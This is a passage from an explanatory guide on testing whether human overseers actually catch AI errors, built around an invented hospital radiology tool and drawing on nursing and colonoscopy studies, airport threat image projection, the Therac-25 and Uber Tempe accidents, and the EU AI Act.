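Testing the machine alone is easiest. The hospital can run the tool on its own scans for some weeks without showing anyone the readings, then compare them with what surgery and later scans revealed. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

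The radiologists' unaided performance should also be measured before they start using the tool. If working with the tool changes how well they read images without it, a later baseline will be wrong, and the tool may look more helpful than it is.

The third measurement, of the person and the machine together, has to cover cases in which the machine is right, slightly wrong and badly wrong. For example, if a patient has a bleed, a displayed chance of 45 percent is slightly wrong and one of 3 percent is badly wrong.

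Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment of this kind in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, and also published it in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Their method, joint activity testing, measures how people perform with a machine across increasingly challenging cases, including some that the machine handles badly.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw the AI's percentage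 prediction of an emergency, AI annotations that marked relevant data, both or neither.

Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100 percent because it depends on telling two groups of patients apart. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for stable patients, a gap of 4 points (invented ratings). On a score based on that gap, a fall of 100 percent would close it, and a fall of 120 percent would reverse it, so she would worry more about the stable patients. Morey and colleagues do report that participants with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

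Separate tests would have suggested that the nurses and the algorithm would work well together, because neither did better on every case and the algorithm struggled with some that unaided nurses found easy. But the nurses got those easy cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction. Showing annotations alongside the prediction made no significant difference. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that lack of effort was not the cause.

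An average could have hidden the harm in the worst cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is at its best in 95 cases out of 100 and at its worst in the other 5. A gain of 60 percent in the first group and a loss of 110 percent in the second would average out to a gain of about 50 percent. Morey and colleagues therefore want testers to report the good, middling and bad cases separately. The hospital also needs to know how often each kind occurs. Otherwise it can't tell whether the bad cases cause one death a year or fifty.

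The experiment is limited as evidence about hospital wards because nearly all the participants were students, and they judged records without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. The figure of 96 to 120 percent also comes from the most misleading predictions, so it shows how bad the results can get but not how often they get that bad.

*Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from Ohio State's data analytics institute (TDAI), says the study sets two minimum requirements. Tests should evaluate people and AI together, and they should include cases where the AI performs well and cases where it performs poorly. Such testing takes more time, money and expertise than running an algorithm on stored data. But most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, which a group of hospitals could manage.

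A version for the hospital might use 20 radiologists and 120 old scans with confirmed answers, 40 for each level of machine error. Half of the radiologists would read the first 60 scans with the tool and the other 60 without it, and the other half would do the reverse. No radiologist would see a scan twice, and every scan would be read both with and without the tool.

In this test the tool would be wrong on two scans out of three, so the radiologists would probably catch more errors than they do in ordinary work. The test is still useful for comparing two displays or finding a type of error that all the radiologists miss. The hospital has to measure radiologists on an ordinary shift to find out what share of errors they normally catch.

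### Seeded errors

One way to test the person and the machine together is to place known errors among the real cases, as airports have done for years. Bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that screeners get little practice or feedback in finding them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the software also measures performance by recording how many of the projected threats each screener finds. At the European airport they studied, screeners found 88 percent of these threats.

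In the hospital, a seeded error could work as follows.

1. The safety team takes an old scan with a confirmed answer, removes the patient's identity and gives it a test record.
2. It attaches a wrong reading, preferably one that the tool really made, and software puts the scan on the ordinary worklist at a random time.
3. The software holds back the radiologist's report, so that nothing reaches a ward or a real patient's record.
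4. When she signs the report or looks up the ward's phone number, the software tells her that the scan was a test, shows the answer and removes the scan. It also removes any seeded scan that nobody has opened within a set time.

The team could instead alter the tool's reading of a current patient's scan. That would be harder to recognise as a test, but a software fault could then send the false reading to the ward. Using old scans avoids this risk, though each one still takes about five minutes that a real patient might need. Suspending the tests whenever the queue is long would solve that problem, but the catch rate would then be measured only in quiet hours. One seeded scan a day is a tolerable load even when the queue is long.

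Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures, because it makes errors more common. If the hospital added 30 seeded errors a day to the tool's own 30, the error rate would double from 3 percent to about 6. In the signal detection model used earlier, the radiologist's best threshold would shift, and her catch rate would rise from 25 to about 37 percent. She would also override about 8 correct readings a day instead of 3. With one seeded error a day, her catch rate would rise by less than a percentage point.

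Airports want this effect because it makes screeners more willing to report a real weapon. A hospital could make the same choice to reduce missed bleeds, and permanently keep seeding heavily. The only mistake would be to measure the catch rate during a month of heavy seeding and assume it will stay the same after the seeding stops.

People may also recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34 percent were rated unrealistic in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common for loose items in a tray (65 percent) than for bags (8 percent). Screeners found 88 percent of the projected threats overall. If they found every unrealistic one, they found about 82 percent of the realistic ones. Screeners might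 also learn to look for signs of editing instead of for weapons.

In a hospital, an old scanner's image quality or a missing patient history could reveal that a scan was seeded as a test. The safety team can ask radiologists after each test whether they had guessed it was one. A less obvious bias comes from using the tool's known past errors. Somebody eventually found those errors, so they may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found yet.

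### How many seeded errors are enough

To estimate a catch rate to within a chosen margin at 95 percent confidence, the usual approximation is

number of seeded errors = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin².

For a rate near 80 percent and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62. If the rate is nearer 50 percent, the hospital needs 97.

The hospital needs a different calculation to show that misses are rare. If radiologists missed 5 percent of errors, the chance that they would catch 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. So if they catch all 59 seeded errors, the hospital can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

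| What the hospital wants to establish | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| Catch rate near 80%, to within 10 points | 62 seeded errors |
| Catch rate near 80%, to within 5 points | 246 seeded errors |
| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses in the test | 59 seeded errors |
| Miss rate below 5%, with one miss in the test | 93 seeded errors |
| False-override rate below 1%, with none in the test | 299 correct readings |

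Seeding 62 errors at one a day takes two months and gives a single estimate for the whole department and one mix of errors. Separate estimates for missed bleeds and false marks would take 62 of each, and separate estimates for ten radiologists would take 620 errors, or about 20 months. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If one radiologist misses nearly every seeded error and reads half of the seeded scans, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

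Filling in the last row takes the most cases but no deception. The hospital can count how many of the tool's correct readings the radiologists overrode, using real patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a later scan or operation.

### What to log during use

Once the tool is in use, the seeded errors show over time how often reviewers catch mistakes, and the confirmed cases show how often they override the tool when it is right. The random review of unflagged scans shows whether the tool itself is getting worse.

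Software can record review times and queue lengths. If a careful reading takes five minutes and a radiologist signs a third of her reports within 30 seconds, she is probably not checking those scans, though some may have been easy. The log should show the longest waits in the queue as well as the average.

The hospital should also watch for drift, a gradual change in the cases the tool receives. It can track the share of blurred scans, patients' ages, the scanner model and the proportion of scans the tool marks. If the tool has marked 7 percent of scans for a year and now marks 4 percent, something has changed, even if all the radiologists are satisfied with the tool.

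Software can also log overrides, but the rate alone is ambiguous. According to Sánchez, a rate close to zero may mean that radiologists are accepting everything without looking, that the tool is very accurate, that the cases are easy, or that the software leaves no practical way to disagree. A high rate may mean that people are dismissing the tool out of irritation.

Suppose overrides fall from 30 a day to 10 after a software update. If radiologists still catch the same share of seeded errors, the update probably improved the tool. If they catch only half the share they did before, the radiologists have changed. The override log looks the same in both cases. The log would be more informative if radiologists recorded a short reason whenever they overrode the tool or accepted a reading they had doubted.

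### Whether people lose the skill

A falling catch rate may also have a slower cause, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in operators who mostly monitor.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

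Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why this doesn't prove that doctors lost skill. The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. It is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference alone should have raised detection slightly. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change.

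The study drew several letters. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses. They also repeated that any trial comparing doctors with and without AI can exaggerate its benefit if doctors in the no-AI group use AI in their other work, because their unaided performance may have declined.

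A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
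|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that plans to remove its tool, but a hospital that uses AI every day still needs its doctors to work well without it when the server fails. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or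 fewer colonoscopies in the last period, and the measure left out the smallest polyps. Doctors also gain experience over three and a half years, which could have hidden a decline.

In a long-term Japanese study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept up their performance in procedures without AI. *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 letter from the same team, reports no evidence of skill loss but urges caution because the doctors switched between working with and without AI throughout. These studies make a temporary loss of skill plausible, but its size is uncertain, and none of them involved radiologists.

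Hospitals can protect against the loss of skill without waiting for a better study. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In *The oversight paradox*, the World Economic Forum says institutions should require such practice instead of leaving it to individuals. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, gives the European endoscopy society's position that departments should monitor performance before, during and after introducing AI. It adds that a period without the AI may be necessary to measure unaided skill fairly. These recommendations rest on expert opinion, and Sánchez notes that nobody knows how often departments should audit unaided work or how small a decline the audits could detect.

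The 20 ordinary scans a day that the radiologist reads without the tool should keep her in practice, but they contain only about one bleed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent in the share of bleeds she finds unaided, the audit would need about 290 bleeds from before the change and 290 from after it. At one a day, collecting each set would take more than nine months. A yearly test on stored scans, many of them with bleeds, would be quicker, but people search harder when they expect to find something.

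### When to retrain, narrow or stop

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results, and people find it easier to explain away a bad month than to switch off a tool they have paid for. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which results will trigger action. EU rules require screeners at many airports to take remedial training if they find too few projected threats, and to pass an image test before they return to screening. A hospital might use the following equivalents, whose thresholds are invented.

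| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Radiologists catch fewer than 70% of 62 seeded errors, when the expected rate is 80% | Check workload and the display, then retrain and retest |
| Random review finds twice the expected error rate in one group, such as children | Refer all scans in that group to a radiologist |
| Scans wait longer than the time test allows on three days in a month | Refer fewer scans or add staff, and tell the wards which readings nobody has checked |
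| Estimated harm exceeds the stated maximum, or a software fault sends readings to the wrong patients | Stop using the tool |

For each threshold, reducing false alarms means missing more problems. With 62 seeded errors, a department whose true catch rate is still 80 percent would by chance score below 70 percent, and so trigger a response, about 3 times in 100. A department whose true rate had dropped to 60 percent would trigger a response about 95 times in 100, but one whose rate had dropped to 70 percent would trigger it only about half the time.

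A running total can reveal a decline before all 62 results are in. The Japanese researchers used one such method, cumulative summation, to track doctors' detection over time. In the hospital, each missed seeded error would add 0.8 to the total and each caught one would subtract 0.2. At a catch rate of 80 percent, the total stays roughly level. At 60 percent, it rises by about 2 for every ten seeded errors. The safety team can set the total at which it will investigate.

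Retraining is the easiest response to order, but there is little evidence that it works. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. If radiologists have two minutes for a reading that needs five, the hospital should fix the time shortage before it sends them on a course.

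Narrowing the tool's task is often a better response when the errors cluster. If the tool starts to misread scans from one new scanner, the hospital can exclude that scanner the same day and keep using the tool on scans from the others. The excluded scans then add to the radiologists' queue, so the hospital has to check that the radiologists have time to read them.

Mori and colleagues say that departments may consider withdrawing an AI system if they observe unwanted effects, and a lack of benefit can be reason enough. Zhou reports that Stanford's endoscopy unit tried a polyp-detection device for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of colonoscopies with the device and 41.8 percent without it, and the unit did not continue using it.

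A tool that reads scans around the clock also needs somebody on every shift who can switch it off without asking the vendor or a committee, and a rehearsed plan for reading scans without it. The hospital should repeat the joint test with the corrected version before switching the tool back on. Morey and colleagues warn that a patch can introduce new weaknesses, and radiologists who learned to watch for the old fault may not notice a new one.

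## Judging what safety claim the person's presence supports

If the hospital tells its patients that "a radiologist reviews every output", the statement may be true on every shift and still mislead them. It describes what the radiologist does, but patients will take it to mean that she catches the errors. False assurance occurs when the presence of a person or an extra sensor leads people to believe that a system is safer than it is.

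False assurance is most dangerous when managers act on it. Suppose an automatic recheck used to find 3 of the 5 bleeds that the tool missed each day, leaving 2 (the hospital's figures are still invented). The hospital brings in radiologists to check every reading, assumes they will catch 90 percent of the missed bleeds, and cancels the recheck to save money. It expects to miss one bleed every two days. The radiologists actually catch only half of the missed bleeds and also dismiss some correct marks, so the hospital now misses 3.4 bleeds a day, up from 2 before they arrived.

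Other people can be falsely reassured too. The radiologist may look less closely because she believes the tool has safeguards she can't see. A regulator may ask fewer questions about a system that has an overseer, and a patient may see no need for a second opinion. The EDPS warns that both organisations that use automated systems and the people affected by them may wrongly expect operators to catch every anomaly.

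### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. An earlier model had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

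When the machine detected a fault, it often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to an FDA memo quoted in *The Operator Interface*, a companion page to the investigation, the operator's manual did not explain the codes, and nothing in the documentation suggested they could mean danger to a patient. The operator could press "P" to proceed after faults the machine treated as minor, up to five times before a full reset. One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

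An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's malfunction messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had also told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", so she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the display also indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the technician gave it again.

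More vigilance would not have helped much, because the operator had no reading that showed the overdose. The hospital's radiologist would be in the same position if the tool displayed "error 54" instead of "image too blurred to read".

False assurance also delayed the discovery of the fault. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer modified the machines and claimed the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. A woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, in December 1985 developed a striped reddening of the skin, but her treatment continued. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until after investigators had understood later accidents. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup can fail for the same reason as the system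 it is supposed to protect.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how many other protections Uber had limited or removed.

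| Protection | State on the night of the crash |
|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Held back for one second, then available only if it could prevent the collision entirely |
| Alarm to the driver | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Second operator in the car | Removed about five months earlier |
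| Supervisors' review of cabin video | Rarely carried out |

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which started the one-second delay. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay started.

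She was looking down at the time. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided or softened the collision. The arrangement therefore probably gave an attentive driver enough time, but Uber did little to make sure its drivers were attentive. It filmed them but seldom watched the recordings.

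Uber had a technical reason for each change. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, the car's brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands, and a new tablet had simplified the second operator's note-taking. The investigation showed that each removal left the driver responsible for more, and that Uber had no safety manager with relevant experience to assess their combined effect. It did not establish that managers removed these protections because they felt safe with a driver in the car. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

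The driver's presence also reduced what the state required of Uber. An Arizona executive order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that they met certain conditions. Uber had a driver in the car, so it filed no declaration. Filing one might have changed little, since the state had no process for checking the declarations' accuracy. But under the order, companies could put a person in the seat instead of giving the state information about the system.

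The NTSB, which does not assign legal liability, gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), did not explain why. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee.

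Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) write in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the driver bore both criminal and civil liability. The driver was the only one convicted of a crime, but the claim about civil liability is hard to reconcile with Meyer (2019), who reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. A settlement isn't a court's finding of fault, but it does mean that Uber dealt with the family's claim itself instead of leaving it to its employee.

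### Blame and legitimacy

Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for an accident despite having had limited control over the system. The term compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had no direct gauge of the cooling water level in a critical tank, and inferring it from another tank misled them. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish also discusses the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover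 itself goes wrong, the rules have no category for the failure except pilot error.

Elish does not think this happens in every accident, and gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. The Tempe driver only partly fits the idea, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But she had no control over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the missing colleague.

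Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a broader argument about regulation. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while stricter ones demand "meaningful" human review. Green argues that they share two flaws:

1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
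2. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies pass responsibility to low-level staff.

The evidence on catch rates largely supports the first point, as long as the word "reliably" stays in it, because overseers in those experiments did catch some errors. The second point is about what agencies do, which a survey of policy documents can't show. Supporting it would take evidence that agencies bought tools they would otherwise have rejected, or tested them less, because a person would sign the decisions.

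Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. But people make mistakes without algorithms too. In the invented hospital, radiologists make 40 errors a day working alone and 34 with the tool, so keeping the tool out until the evidence is complete would also do harm.

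### The case for keeping the person

An overseer can be useful even if she catches few errors. She may know something about the patient that the tool doesn't. A patient can ask her to explain or reconsider a reading, and she can be held accountable for it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* discusses these benefits and concludes that organisations should decide what the overseer is for and design the job around that, instead of giving up on oversight.

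There is also evidence that people correct AI errors outside the laboratory. In-Mind cites De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), who studied a US child-welfare hotline where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. It probably helped that they also had information from the call. However, the EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

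Much of the disagreement disappears once an organisation says which benefit it claims. If it says that overseers reduce errors, it needs to measure how often they catch errors and how often they wrongly override the AI. If it says that they provide a route of appeal, it should count how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often the overseer changes a wrong decision. A radiologist who can explain a reading but not change it offers much less than patients probably assume. Evidence that wrong decisions persist on appeal, or that organisations cut other safeguards after adding an overseer, would support Green.

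According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved. The size of the effect in practice is unclear because participants in many of these studies imagined a future use. One paper that In-Mind cites, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), suggests that this reassurance has a limit. In that study, 2,280 people saw identical medical advice labelled as coming from a physician, an AI or both. They rated the advice as less reliable when the label included AI, even alongside a physician.

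Greater comfort is false assurance only if it exceeds the real gain in safety. To test this, researchers could describe the same tool to four groups of patients. One group would hear that the tool works alone, and another that a doctor reviews its output. The third would hear that the doctor catches 5 percent of the tool's errors, and the fourth that the doctor catches 50 percent. If patients told only that a doctor reviews the output trusted the system as much as those told "50 percent", their trust would be false assurance wherever doctors actually caught only 5 percent. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment or measured the corresponding effect on managers and regulators, for whom the evidence comes mainly from accidents such as the one in Tempe and from the wording of rules.

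### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires those who develop high-risk AI systems, or market them under their own name, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

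Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, whereas the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload and management also affect it. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce, because many decisions have no known right answer against which to prove that the overseer wrongly accepted the AI's output. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

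Making people aware of the risk is a weak remedy, since explicit warnings did not prevent the crashes in Volvo's tests. A hospital can test its radiologists and the tool together to measure how far the radiologists' accuracy falls when the tool is wrong, without having to prove bias in any single case.

The Act originally set its rules to start on August 2, 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An assessor should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not an older summary.

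The EDPS's 2025 paper is more specific than Article 14 about how oversight fails, though it offers no legal interpretation. It lists assumptions that organisations should not make, for example that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, or that oversight can make up for a defective algorithm. As an example of the second, it says the makers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on cancer doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, though many doctors lacked the time or tools to do so. Its most useful advice for a safety case is that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding by itself.

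Under a long-standing US federal rule, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. The rule makes clear who must decide in an emergency, and the pilot has the controls and long training to act on that authority. But the rule doesn't show that a pilot will notice a particular fault in time, so Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS needed separate evidence. A hospital policy that makes the radiologist "responsible for the final report" also only assigns responsibility, so an assessor shouldn't count it as evidence that she catches errors.

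### How much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person can affect the result. They treat the person as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can consult for answers. A consultation counts as real only if the person's answers can change the result in some way other than stopping the process.

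| Set-up | Formal equivalent | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring: the person can only let the process continue or stop it | Total function | The radiologist can release the tool's report or block it |
| Endpoint action: the person makes one real decision, at the end | Many-one reduction | She sees the tool's finding and writes the report herself |
| Involved interaction: person and machine exchange information repeatedly | Turing reduction | She tells the tool about a past operation, has it re-examine an area, and then questions the new result |

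The classification helps to identify empty safety claims. A radiologist who must approve each report is in the loop even if she can't correct it, but Chiodo and colleagues would call her role trivial monitoring. They argue that the law should push designers towards involved interaction, which gives people the most influence.

They also claim that explainability unavoidably trades off against legal responsibility. In an involved interaction, each question and answer reveals something about how the result was reached, but the more exchanges there are, the harder it is to tell which one caused a mistake. With a single decision at the end, responsibility is easier to assign, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

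This is plausible as a tendency, but "unavoidable" overstates it. If the hospital logs every exchange and can rerun the tool with one answer changed, it can sometimes find the step that mattered. The law can also divide responsibility without tracing the exact cause. Chiodo and colleagues themselves cite British asbestos cases in which courts made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure.

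The type of set-up is also a poor guide to how many errors people catch. Chiodo and colleagues class the Tempe driver's role as trivial monitoring, yet braking in time would have saved Herzberg. A radiologist in an involved interaction could still accept every wrong answer the AI gives, or tire after several exchanges.

### Rewriting the claim

"A human reviews every output" doesn't say what the person can see, how long she has, how many errors she catches or what happens when she misses one. The hospital could replace it with this:

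> With the current software, radiologists who read no more than 85 scans per eight-hour shift, with the original image on screen, catch at least 40 percent of the bleeds the tool misses. They dismiss no more than 4 percent of the bleeds it marks correctly. They open every scan within 35 minutes. If a radiologist misses a bleed, an automatic recheck and a rule on observing patients with symptoms still apply.

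An assessor can check each part of this claim against evidence (the results below are invented).

| Part of the claim | Evidence | When the hospital must withdraw or retest it |
|---|---|---|
| Catches at least 40% of missed bleeds | Radiologists caught 49 of 97 seeded errors of this kind | New software, new display or a falling catch rate |
| Dismisses at most 4% of correct marks | They dismissed 6 of 300 marks that later scans or surgery confirmed | More false alarms, which may lead them to dismiss more marks |
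| At most 85 scans per shift | Twelve radiologist shifts on the daily rota | Any day with fewer shifts or more scans |
| Opened within 35 minutes | The longest waits in the log, including nights | Any wait over the limit |
| Other safeguards remain | A test with the radiologist's review left out | Removal of or changes to either safeguard |

The limits of 40 and 4 percent are more cautious than the measured rates of about 51 and 2 percent because they allow for chance at 95 percent confidence. At those limits, the radiologists would fail to catch 3 of the tool's 5 missed bleeds and would wrongly dismiss 1.8 of its 45 correct marks. The radiologists and the tool together would therefore miss 4.8 bleeds a day, compared with 5 for the tool alone. This evidence supports a claim that review reduces missed bleeds, though perhaps only slightly, but not that it reduces errors overall, since the best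 estimate is 34 wrong readings with the radiologists and 30 without them.

The conditions also show what it would take to make the original sentence true. One radiologist can properly review 85 scans in a shift, so a hospital with only one on duty should claim that she reviews 85 selected scans and state separately how safe the tool is on the rest.

To test the last part of the claim, the assessor should set the radiologist's catch rate to zero. The same test for the operator in Tempe would have left an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and a plan to slow down gradually. In the hospital, the tool misses 5 bleeds and the recheck finds 3 of them. The observation rule may protect one or both of the other 2 patients, if they have symptoms. If the remaining risk is more than the hospital would accept from the tool alone, the hospital is counting on the radiologist to prevent deaths. It should state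 this in the claim and base her required catch rate on the number of deaths it needs her to prevent.
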